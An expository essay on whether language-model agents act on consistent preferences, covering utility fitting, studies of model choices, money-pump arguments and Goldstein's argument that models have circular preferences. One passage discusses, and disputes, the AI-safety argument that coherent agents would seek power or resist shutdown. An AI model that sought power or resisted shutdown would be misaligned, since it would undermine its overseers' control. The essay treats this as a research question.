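# Do language-model agents act on consistent preferences? Sequential choices, money pumps and goals over long tasks

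## Preferences, answers and actions in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Companies use such models to build chatbots and, increasingly, agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions for a user, such as running programs, searching the web, negotiating or allocating money. When a model is asked to choose between two outcomes, its answers often fit a single ranking. An agent makes many choices in a row, with its earlier ones in view, and has to carry out what it picks, so its choices may not fit the same ranking. Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this matters in practice because a person who delegates decisions cannot specify in advance what she wants in every case. The model's own preferences settle whatever she left open, and if they are circular, so that it prefers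 A to B, B to C and C to A, another party may be able to exploit them to take her money.

### How a model produces an answer

The text that a model receives before it produces its next output is its context. This covers the instructions, the user's messages and everything the model itself has already written. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

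P(i) = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

Here s_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the tokens with the highest logits.

The software then uses the probabilities to choose a word. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein gives the example of a model that, given the text "long explanations of AI are", assigns "dull" a probability of 0.4, "fascinating" 0.3 and "irrelevant" 0.3. Greedy selection always picks the most likely word, which here is "dull". If the software samples instead, it draws a word at random according to the probabilities, and "dull" appears in about four runs out of ten. Chatbots usually sample, often after discarding the least likely words. The software adds the chosen word to the context and runs the model again, repeating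 this until the answer is complete. When the user replies, the software feeds the whole conversation back into the model.

To make an agent, a developer gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next command. An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it observed and did in a run. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of this loop in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They told models that they had some free time, gave them a command line, a web search, a page fetcher and a tool for declaring themselves done, and stopped each run after ten turns.

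Long jobs produce more text than a context can hold, so many agents also keep notes or files outside it. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to care about privacy and stores a policy document that says so. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the document can constrain the next action only if the software has placed it, or some other reminder of privacy, in the model's current context.

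### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a model says it would choose or value when its answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is the ranking implied by choices whose consequences the model faces, such as having to do the task it picked. An isolated question is a single choice put to the model in a fresh context, with no record of other choices.

An isolated question can elicit either a stated or a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues showed models two tasks and required them to name one on the first line of the reply, then start on it straight away. They count the choice as a revealed preference, even though the model begins by stating it, because it fixes what the model does next. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) told a model that it controlled a runaway trolley, asked whether it would switch tracks, and called the answer a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues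 object that the trolley was still hypothetical and that the model had no plausible reason to think it faced a real choice. Their stricter usage seems right here, since the distinction is meant to find out whether anything changes when the answer has effects. The stakes are still fairly low, because a model has no wages to lose and, in most of these experiments, choosing a task only means that the model does it.

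### Choice probability and the utility model

Because sampling makes the output vary, asking once says little. Researchers repeat the question and record the choice probability, that is, how often the model picks one option over another. They then look for a utility model: one number for each option, fitted so that the differences between the numbers predict the choice probabilities. The commonest form is the Bradley-Terry model,

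P(i over j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

where u_i and u_j are the utilities of options i and j. Equal utilities give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as the gap grows.

If three tasks, A, B and C, have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, the model chooses A over B 62% of the time and B over C 62% of the time, because the gap in utility is 0.5 in both pairs. It chooses A over C 73% of the time, because that gap is 1. Adding ten to all three utilities would not change these percentages, since the formula uses only the gaps.

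In practice, researchers start with counts of the model's choices and fit the utilities that make those counts most probable. Sometimes no utilities fit. If a model picks A over B 62% of the time and B over C 62% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula requires it to pick A over C 73% of the time. If it picked A over C only half the time, no Bradley-Terry utilities could match its choices. With 500 options, there are 124,750 pairs but only 499 independent utility gaps, so if utilities fitted on some of the pairs predict the rest, that is some evidence that they describe the model's choices.

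The Thurstone model is a close alternative that treats the utility of each option as a draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that x beats y is then Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve has much the same shape, but the separate variances allow for options on which the language model's choices are unusually erratic.

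When a language model answers with a single token, the Bradley-Terry formula is more than an approximation because, as Buchanan and Foster point out, softmax already has the form of a standard economic model of noisy choice. With two permitted answers, the odds between them depend only on the gap between their logits divided by the temperature. If the three utilities above are logits at temperature 1, then halving the temperature raises A over B from 62% to 73% and A over C from 73% to 88%, and at temperatures near zero the model picks A every time. A choice probability therefore depends on both how strongly the model favors an option and the temperature, which somebody else sets. Only the ranking is unaffected by temperature. The equivalence also fails if a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the final logits then depend on which reasoning was sampled.

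Another limitation is that the logits belong to answer labels in a particular prompt. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose among investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. The rankings were almost always transitive, meaning that a model that chose one portfolio over a second and the second over a third also chose the first over the third. Yet moving a portfolio within the menu could change the value the model attached to it, and adding a portfolio that was plainly worse than another on offer could change the strength of preference between the original two. Researchers who fit utilities try to correct for position. Wang and colleagues, for instance, add a constant to the Bradley-Terry gap to account for any general tendency to choose one label.

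### The finding of February 2025

Interest in these questions rose after Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that the isolated choices of large models fit a utility function well, and that the fit improves with capability. They wrote 500 short outcomes, among them receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, usually running each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and presenting each pair in both orders. Asking about every pair was impractical, so an algorithm repeatedly selected pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons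 so far. They fitted a Thurstone model to the results.

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence partly by how often the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in pairs not used for the fitting. They also measured confidence, or how far the choice probabilities lay from 50% after averaging over both orders of the options. A third measure was the chance that three random outcomes form a cycle, in which the model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. All three measures improved as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, and the chance of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. The researchers also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

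When two outcomes were close in value, some models chose the same answer letter regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fixed letter, plausibly, as a way of expressing indifference when the format forbids a tie, and averaging over the two orders did improve the fit. But averaging also removes the effect of order from the data, and that effect would influence an agent's choices in use because an agent usually sees its options in only one order.

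The model answered each question with a single letter, and its choices had no consequences. The study came closest to an agent's situation in a robustness check, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered the same questions in the middle of long software-engineering logs. The utilities barely changed. This is evidence that a large amount of unrelated technical text has little effect on the answers, but the logs contained no earlier choices between the outcomes, so the check did not test whether the model's answers would be consistent with such choices.

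Later studies have repeated the central result on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They add that ranking one outcome above another does not by itself show that the preferred outcome motivates anything the model does. Wang and colleagues studied revealed preferences in twenty models and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones.

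Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) pose a sharper challenge in *Incoherent Values?*. They argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the values extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the 2025 study, rewrote each as a ladder of seven versions from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 outside statements. For each statement, the curve showing how often a model chose each version should never fall as the versions improve. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the curves passed this test, ranging from 10.1% for a base model without chat training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The models could usually tell which version was better, since their choices in direct comparisons matched the ladder's order 97.3% of the time. Larger models did not consistently do better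 in the GPT-5.4 family. With reasoning off, the smallest of three models passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three rates.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. A seven-point curve fails if it dips even slightly at any point, yet Ajayi and colleagues report that rising curves fit the data closely on average. A flat curve passes, however, so a model that always chooses the ladder, or always chooses against it, scores better than it should. A reasonable reading is that a single ranking predicts most isolated choices of recent models, but the finer distinctions it implies are unreliable.

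### From isolated answers to an agent's conduct

A ranking drawn from isolated choices doesn't show whether a model's actions match it, whether the model's choices in sequence are consistent, or whether the model keeps pursuing a goal over a long task. A model that picks A over C in 73% of fresh contexts may not start on A about that often when it must do the work. An agent that has already taken A over B and B over C, and can see that it did, may still accept C in exchange for A. A sequence of trades that brings an agent back to its original option with less money is called a money pump. An agent that has to pursue a goal through hundreds of steps, or resume it from a page of notes, may no longer be pursuing that goal at the end.

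Doing well in one of these respects does not guarantee doing well in the others. An agent that makes one choice and keeps to it for the rest of the run makes consistent choices. But in 27% of contests between A and C, sampling will produce C at the start, and every later choice will then go against the ranking from the agent's isolated choices. An agent that reproduced its isolated choice probabilities at every step would match the ranking but keep changing tasks. Either agent might lose the user's goal because the instruction had dropped out of the context.

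Isolated questions also cannot measure some of the factors that affect a sequence of choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes three such factors in its account of behaviour: a tendency to repeat earlier choices, a limit on how far ahead the model plans, and a discount on later rewards. The analysis has to drop all three for answers to one-shot questions, because there are no further rounds for them to affect.

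### Whose preferences

Two choices conflict only if the same agent makes them, and it is unclear what counts as a single agent in a language model. The obvious candidate is the model itself, the fixed set of trained weights used in every conversation. Isolated questions test the consistency of this agent, since they pool answers from many fresh contexts. Goldstein, who argues that models asked separate questions are bound to show cyclic preferences, distinguishes this "agent of the model" from an "agent of the context". Within one context, its earlier answers are part of the model's input. If it has given one event a probability of 30% and a second, incompatible event 40%, it can calculate that the probability of one or the other must be 70%. On this view, each context may produce its own agent, which is coherent until the context is replaced and the agent ends.

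Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise attributes what he calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to a virtual entity that exists in the conversation and is tied to a thread of memory. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give his reasons for not attributing them to the model itself: it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts for one set of desires to describe it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive turns of one conversation may run on servers in different states, and each server handles many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin favour a slightly different candidate from Chalmers's, the model as it runs in a single conversation. They also take seriously the idea that the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires belong to a persona, a character that the model adopts and that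 can recur elsewhere. If another model takes over halfway through a conversation, Chalmers holds that the same individual continues with the thread, while Beckmann and Butlin hold that a new one begins, because they think the rich internal signals passed from earlier tokens to later ones matter more than the transcript. The two views therefore disagree about experiments in which one model continues another's trajectory, here called handovers.

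For someone who uses an agent for a week's work, the natural unit to check for consistent preferences is the whole system of model, context, notes and tools, rather than the model or a single context. After a restart, the task continues in a new context that holds only a summary, notes or the original instruction, and the user expects the agent's priorities to stay the same. Whether they do depends partly on what the notes preserved. Suppose an agent picks task A over task C, writes nothing down, restarts, and picks C. This is not unusual for the model, since 27% of its fresh answers go to C, and neither context contains a contradiction, but the system as a whole has reversed its choice.

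## When a sequence of reasonable choices ends in a sure loss

Circular preferences can cost an agent money even if it has a good reason for every trade it makes. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells an example from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955). A university can offer a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C because each time she gives up only $500 for the higher rank. But she prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference matters more to her than the rank. The dean gives her contract A, then charges her $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B and from B to A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same swaps.

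The story is the usual argument against circular preferences. One weakness is that the candidate never considers what the dean will do next. Whether an agent that thinks ahead will still lose money depends on how it chooses when it knows that more offers are coming.

### Three ways to choose in sequence

A decision tree is a map of the points at which an agent must choose and of where each choice leads. Gustafsson's tree for the money pump has three such points, and to keep things simple he charges only for the last trade. Write A− for A minus a small payment, small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. The agent also prefers C to A−, as it would if it prefers C to A. It starts with A and knows the whole schedule in advance:

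- The exploiter offers C for A. If the agent refuses, trading stops and it keeps A.
- If it accepted, the exploiter offers B for C. If the agent refuses, trading stops and it keeps C.
- If it accepted again, the exploiter offers A− for B. The agent ends with B if it refuses and with A− if it accepts.

A naive chooser takes whatever looks best now, as if it would never choose again. If it starts with A and prefers C to A, B to C, and A− (a worse version of A) to B, it accepts all three offers to trade and ends with A−, although it could have kept A by refusing the first.

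Usage varies, and Gustafsson calls this chooser "myopic". Following Pollak (1968) and Hammond (1976), he reserves "naive" for someone who picks an attractive plan without asking whether they will stick to it. A naive chooser is no safer than a myopic one. It may reasonably set out to get B, since B is no worse a target than A or C when the preferences run in a circle, but once it has B, it would rather have A−.

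A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and takes them as given. It reasons by backward induction, from the last choice to the first. At the third offer it would take A−, which it prefers to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A−, while refusing would leave it with C. It prefers C, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, and refusing leaves it with A. It prefers C to A, so it accepts the first offer and keeps C, having paid nothing. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, recommended this approach to people whose wishes about spending and saving change over time, advising them to choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

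A resolute chooser adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it, even where it would otherwise choose differently. In this tree it could plan to refuse everything and keep A, or to trade twice and stop at B. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, reads McClennen, the main defender of resolute choice, as holding that the later self should follow the earlier self's plan because it is a fair compromise from which both gain. McClennen did not think that an earlier self can simply bind a later one.

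### A pump that works against foresight

The sophisticated agent escaped because refusing an offer ended the trading. Rabinowicz removes that exit by having the exploiter repeat any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. The agent always accepts the last offer, since it prefers the new item and no more offers follow. If it has already swapped A for C, accepting the second offer will lead to A− and refusing will lead to B. It prefers A−, so it accepts. If it refused the first offer and still has A, the same reasoning shows that it will trade twice and finish with B. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A− and refusing it leads to B, so the agent accepts and makes all three trades, ending with A−.

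Backward induction is controversial in a case like this. The agent has to predict that it will choose rationally even at points it could reach only by making a mistake, and an agent that has just made one might well stop trusting itself to choose rationally. Gustafsson therefore prefers a different decision tree, the Upfront Money Pump, which he and Rabinowicz devised. The agent again starts with A, but now accepting an offer ends the trading, and refusing one brings the next offer.

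| | Standard pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | C for A | A− for A |
| Second offer | B for C | B for A |
| Third offer | A− for B | C for A |
| Trading stops when the agent | refuses | accepts |
| Sophisticated agent ends with | C | A− |

At the third offer the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so at the second offer it would take B, which it prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B, so the agent accepts A−, which it prefers to B, and pays for something it already has. It could keep A without paying by refusing all three offers, but it knows it would not refuse them all, so it cannot expect that result.

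The tree avoids the difficulty about trust because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. Gustafsson proves this by contradiction. If the agent could reach the third offer without having made a mistake, it could still trust itself to take C there. Refusing B would then have been a mistake, which contradicts the assumption. Similarly, if the agent could reach the second offer without a mistake, it would take B there, so refusing A− would have been a mistake. The only rational choice is therefore to pay at the first offer. If the agent's preferences are strong enough to survive small changes in money, a longer chain of the same kind will extract more than $1,000,000.

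Ahmed, another philosopher, suggests that the agent could regulate itself by avoiding, where it can, any option that may end in a result it would not have picked from the full set. A− is such a result, since A is the same thing without the payment, so this agent would refuse the first offer. Gustafsson answers with a pump that includes a lottery. The agent holds a ticket that will yield A, B or C with equal probability, and it can pay a small fee now to be left alone. If it declines, the exploiter waits for the draw and then offers to swap the drawn option for one the agent prefers, at double the fee. The agent would accept C in place of A, A in place of B, or B in place of C. Declining therefore gives it equal chances of A, B and C minus the double fee, so it does better to pay the single fee at once. Neither choice leads to the result it would have picked from the full set, which is the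 ticket with no fee, so self-regulation gives it no reason to decline.

Levi, a critic of all such sequential arguments, objected that the agent never chooses a worse option over a better one. When it pays at the first offer, it cannot choose to keep A to the end, because it can only predict what it will do later. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given the preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their circularity is what prevents the agent from keeping A.

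### Keeping to a plan

A resolute agent could plan to refuse all three offers in the upfront pump and then follow that plan. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how it might do so and thinks none successfully defends circular preferences.

On the simplest account, the agent keeps A at the third offer although it prefers C. Gustafsson holds that choosing against one's own overall preference is irrational, because that preference already reflects everything one cares about. Keeping to the plan may earlier have been the way to avoid paying for A, but by the third offer the payment is no longer in question, and the agent is turning down something it would rather have.

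Adopting the plan might change the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants C. The agent then keeps its money, but only by giving up its cyclic preferences. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Alternatively, adopting the plan might make it impossible to deviate, as the rope that tied Odysseus to the mast did for him. But binding oneself is a further option that the original decision tree does not contain. If the tree did contain it, one could set its price higher than the agent's loss from the pump.

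McClennen suggested that the agent might have a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that the outcomes should include this preference, along with everything else the agent cares about. At the third offer, the agent would then choose between "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having broken it", and could consistently prefer the first. He doubts that it has any reason to, because whatever led it to adopt the plan no longer applies, and having once decided to do something is not a reason to do it. He treats a dislike of being money-pumped in the same way, since by the last trade in the standard pump, the chance to keep A without paying is a sunk cost. On the remaining account, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This does not hold the agent to its plan here, because it prefers C, but the account matters when the agent has no preference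 either way.

These replies are fairly persuasive about what is rational, but they do not show that a resolute agent loses money. Suppose a developer gives an agent with circular preferences a fixed rule never to pay for what it already holds. In the upfront pump, the agent refuses A−, then takes B to stop itself from going on to C. It ends with something it likes less than A, but the exploiter had to give up B and collected no fee.

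Rabinowicz concludes, more narrowly than Gustafsson, that an agent should avoid circular preferences if it is going to decide on each offer separately. All these schemes work only on such an agent. An agent that chose once among whole sequences of trades would never choose the one ending in A−, since refusing every trade gives the same result with more money. Most agents have to make their decisions piecemeal over time, because considering every future choice at once is laborious and they may lack the self-control to follow through on a plan that long. A language model running in a loop also decides piecemeal, one action per step, although it can write a plan into its context and consult it.

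Levi had a simpler reason for thinking circular preferences irrational. He argued that an agent offered A, B and C together would have nothing to choose, since it would prefer another option to each one. Rabinowicz replies that the agent may still find one worth choosing. An agent's preferences between pairs of options do not determine what it chooses from a larger set.

### Options the agent cannot rank

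An agent can also lack a full ranking because it has no view about some pairs. Suppose A+ is a job in one city, A is the same job at a slightly lower salary, and B is a very different job somewhere else. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. Gustafsson calls this missing comparison a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences. A gap differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer A+ to B for the slightly higher salary.

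The exploiter offers the agent B in exchange for A+. The agent has no preference between them, so it may as well agree. The exploiter then offers A for B, and since the agent has no preference between these either, it may as well agree again. It now has A, which it likes less than A+, although it could have kept A+. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, it had no preference that favoured either trade. If it stops at B, the exploiter has only swapped one job for another, with no guaranteed gain.

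An agent can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having turned down A+, it refuses A and keeps B. This rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can predict its later choices. Because it can look ahead, the agent gives up an option only if it can still reach something no worse. Transitivity ensures that the options the rule allows are never worse than those it excludes. Suppose the rule excludes X because X is worse than something the agent turned down. Any option worse than X is also worse than what the agent turned down, so the rule excludes that option too.

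An agent with preferential gaps that follows the rule avoids dominated strategies, meaning those that leave it worse off in some respect and better off in none. Yet it cannot be maximising expected utility (the average of the utilities of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities), because a utility function ranks every pair of options. This undermines a claim often made in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. Writers use this claim to argue that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, because they would avoid dominated strategies, and might therefore seek power or resist being shut down.

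None of the theorems that people usually cite shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid a sure loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy the axioms of completeness (no gaps), transitivity, independence and continuity, but their theorem isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorems are about losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating the axioms can lead to a sure loss, but they rest on premises that one can deny. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. His upfront money pump doesn't, so an agent whose strict preferences form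 a circle can still be exploited, even if an agent that merely has gaps in its preferences can't.

He also has a pump aimed at gaps, in which the agent is merely cautious. The agent starts with A+. The exploiter offers A, then A− (the same job at a still lower salary), then B, then B− (a slightly worse version of B). Accepting any offer ends the trading, and refusing all four leaves the agent with A+. At the fourth offer, the agent has no preference between A+ and B−, so it might take either. At the third, refusing B risks ending with B−, with no chance of anything it prefers to B, so it takes B. At the second, it is in effect choosing between A− and B, and it might take either. At the first, refusing A risks ending with A−, with no chance of anything it prefers to A, so it takes A and gives up part of the salary for nothing.

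An agent that follows the rule is safe here too. It will not accept A− after turning down A, or B− after turning down B. It can also safely refuse the first offer, because refusing can lead only to B or A+, and neither is worse than A.

Gustafsson's answer relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the part of the tree the agent can still reach. By the fourth offer the agent can no longer get B, so having turned it down cannot make it irrational to take B−. He accepts that the agent may keep to an earlier plan when it has no preference against doing so, but he denies that rationality requires it. He also denies that the agent's knowing it will keep to the plan makes the first refusal rational, because he thinks the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent in fact does later. This last step is hard to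 accept, because an agent with good evidence that it will follow the rule seems entitled to rely on that evidence, just as the sophisticated chooser relies on its predictions. And for predicting what an AI agent will do, it is enough that following the rule is permissible and keeps the agent from losing money.

Following the rule is different from having complete preferences. An agent that always keeps B after turning down A+ behaves as if it preferred B to A, but only after that history. If it had started with B, it might have accepted A. The agent fills gaps in its preferences one at a time, as choices force it to, so it would respond differently to new offers than an agent that started with a complete ranking.

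Lotteries are a harder case. If the second offer is a choice between two lotteries that mix A and B in different proportions, neither lottery is necessarily worse than A+, so the rule may allow both. The agent may then end up with A, but this is not a sure loss because that outcome was not certain when it chose. The rule also assumes that the agent is free to refuse offers, which is not always true when other agents can take things by force.

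The agent also has to remember what it turned down. If it restarts from notes that record only that it now holds B, it has no reason to refuse A, and the loss becomes possible again.

### When history should matter

An agent that refuses A because it earlier turned down A+ avoids a sure loss by using its history. An agent can therefore be consistent over time without ignoring its past choices.

An agent is path-independent if its history affects its choices only through the present state. More exactly, let h and h′ be two histories that lead to the same state, with the same options now and later. Path independence requires that

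P(x | h) = P(x | h′)

for every option x, where P(x | h) is the probability that the agent chooses x after history h. An agent for which this fails is path-dependent. Consider two agents that both follow the rule and both hold B. One started with B, and the other got it by giving up A+. When the exploiter offers A, the first may accept and the second will refuse. Their holdings and their options are the same and only the route differs, so the rule violates path independence.

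Path independence is about what an agent does, whereas Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability is about what it is rational to do. Someone who accepts Gustafsson's principle will say that it isn't irrational for either agent to refuse or to accept, but can still observe that the two agents behave differently.

Everything turns on what counts as the state. If it includes the complete record of the past, no two histories ever lead to the same state and every agent is path-independent by default. If it includes only the agent's current holdings, a good deal of sensible behaviour will look like a violation:

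- An agent bought from a supplier, received faulty parts and now buys elsewhere. Its history gave it information about the results of its present options.
- An agent promised a customer the last seat on a flight and now turns down a better price for it. Selling the seat would break a promise, which it would not have done had it made none.
- A person who has eaten pasta three nights running orders fish. Another plate of pasta would give her less pleasure than the first did.

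In all three cases, the past has changed something that matters to the current choice. None of them violates path independence once the state includes what the agent knows, what it owes and how much it has already had. An agent violates path independence if it keeps buying from a supplier just because it did so before, with no new information and no commitment.

Gustafsson discusses a similar case from the economist Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. When the coin comes up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although she had no preference between the children before the toss. Machina concludes that it can be rational to take account of possibilities that are no longer open. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that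 Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it by favour.

Redescription of this kind needs a limit. Otherwise one could excuse any sequence of choices, even a trip round the money pump, by saying that the agent distinguishes A at the start from A at the end. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. People can still disagree about what rationality requires, including whether an agent may care about having once turned down A+. An experimenter can avoid some of this disagreement by deciding beforehand what counts as part of the state. She would then give an agent the same information, obligations and holdings after two different histories, and attribute only the remaining difference in its choices to path dependence. This comparison needs care with language models, because a record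 of earlier choices in the context may also contain new information about the task.

### From "could be pumped" to "will be pumped"

Gustafsson claims less than people sometimes take money-pump arguments to show. He assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. He thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on which offers it happens to get, so the odds of meeting an exploiter are irrelevant to his argument. He says explicitly that he is not trying to show that circular preferences have bad effects. He also accepts evidence that people don't let themselves be money-pumped repeatedly. In his view, someone who notices the pattern and changes her preferences has learned the lesson.

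*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* argues against even this more modest inference, mostly using Dutch books, which are to beliefs what money pumps are to preferences. In one example, Joachim is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He should therefore be willing to pay £50 for a bet that pays £100 if she is both, and to sell for £40 a bet that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist. If he makes both bets, he loses at least £10 whatever the truth about Sarah. The usual conclusion is that his beliefs are irrational.

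The objection is that Joachim's state of mind does not necessarily lead to his bets, since he could have those beliefs and decline to bet. If the beliefs only make the bets very likely, a sure loss may be rare. In the essay's example, someone has 1,000 faulty beliefs, each with a 99% chance of producing the expected bet. The chance that all 1,000 do so is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, which is less than 1 in 20,000. Even when the loss occurs, the fault may lie in the link between beliefs and bets, just as we would criticise the diet and not the love if falling in love made someone eat mud and leaves for a week.

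The essay argues that it is self-defeating to treat the link as one of rationality instead, so that Joachim *ought* to bet as his beliefs suggest. If his beliefs are irrational, he ought to correct them rather than bet on them. The link between preferring C to A and trading A for C can be understood in the same ways, and the same objections apply.

The last objection seems answerable, because the argument can be put as a reductio that does not require anyone to act on irrational preferences. If the preferences were rational, it would be rational to trade on them. But trading on them leads to a sure loss that the agent could have foreseen and avoided, so they are not rational. The point about likelihood is much stronger, particularly for predicting what an agent will do. An agent with circular preferences over A, B and C might still decline an offer because it is suspicious, because it has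 noticed that it held A two trades ago, or because its instructions forbid trading.

The exploiter also makes money only if the payment is small enough that the agent prefers A minus the payment to B. Gustafsson assumes that such a payment always exists, but *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, a short online post, denies this. If one dollar is too much, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of a dollar, but no physical device can produce arbitrarily small chances, so a weak enough preference may be immune. The agent would still trade in circles without paying for as long as anyone let it. The post concedes that in practice such an agent is almost the same as an indifferent one, so the exception matters little financially.

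An agent whose choices vary from one run to the next can complete a money pump without having circular preferences. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the payment is too small to affect the agent's choices, the chance that it trades A for C, then C for B, and then pays to get back to A is 0.27 × 0.62 × 0.62, or about 10%, even though its utilities rank the options consistently. An agent that does have circular preferences, and picks the preferred option in each pair 62% of the time, completes the circuit in only 24% of runs. A single run is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent's preferences are circular, whether it completes the circuit or refuses a trade.

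Offering the trades in the opposite direction distinguishes the two agents. The first agent also goes from A to B to C and back to A in 10% of runs, because the odds around any loop in the Bradley-Terry model multiply to one. The agent with circular preferences does so in only about 5% of runs. A test therefore needs to offer a language model the trades in both directions to tell circular preferences from noise.

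## Whether language models can be money-pumped

A language model might complete a money pump because its preferences are circular or because its choices are partly random. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* is about circular choices, which he thinks follow from how language models produce text.

### Goldstein's argument

Suppose a user asks a model to rank three options, A, B and C. The model assigns some probability to each of the six possible rankings. If the user asks only whether it would choose A or B, the model assigns a probability to each answer. Goldstein assumes semantic coherence, which means that the probability of answering "A" equals the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. He also assumes that the model spreads its probability over several rankings and that each question comes in a fresh context.

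In his example, four rankings share the probability:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | Adds to A over B | Adds to B over C | Adds to C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Every ranking in the table is transitive, yet the model favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 60% to 40%. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, in which most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, although each voter has a consistent ranking. A model that always gives its most likely answer will make all three circular choices. If the software instead samples answers according to their probabilities, the model will make each of these choices 60% of the time.

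Goldstein concludes that the preferences of such models are guaranteed to be intransitive. The example shows only that a model can satisfy his premises and have circular preferences. If any single ranking has a probability above one half, that ranking decides all three comparisons and no cycle is possible. Even a model that is less certain than the one in his example can be free of cycles. Take the three tasks from earlier, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and suppose the model ranks them by choosing a favourite and then choosing between the other two, with the same noise at each step. The six rankings then have these probabilities:

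- A, B, C: 32%
- B, A, C: 22%
- A, C, B: 19%
- C, A, B: 12%
- B, C, A: 8%
- C, B, A: 7%

Every ranking has a probability below the 40% of Goldstein's leading ranking. But the more likely answers are still A over B, B over C and A over C, because all the uncertainty comes from noise around one set of utilities. A cycle requires a particular kind of disagreement among the rankings. If every combination of probabilities for the six rankings were equally likely, a cycle would appear in one case in sixteen, by a standard result in voting theory.

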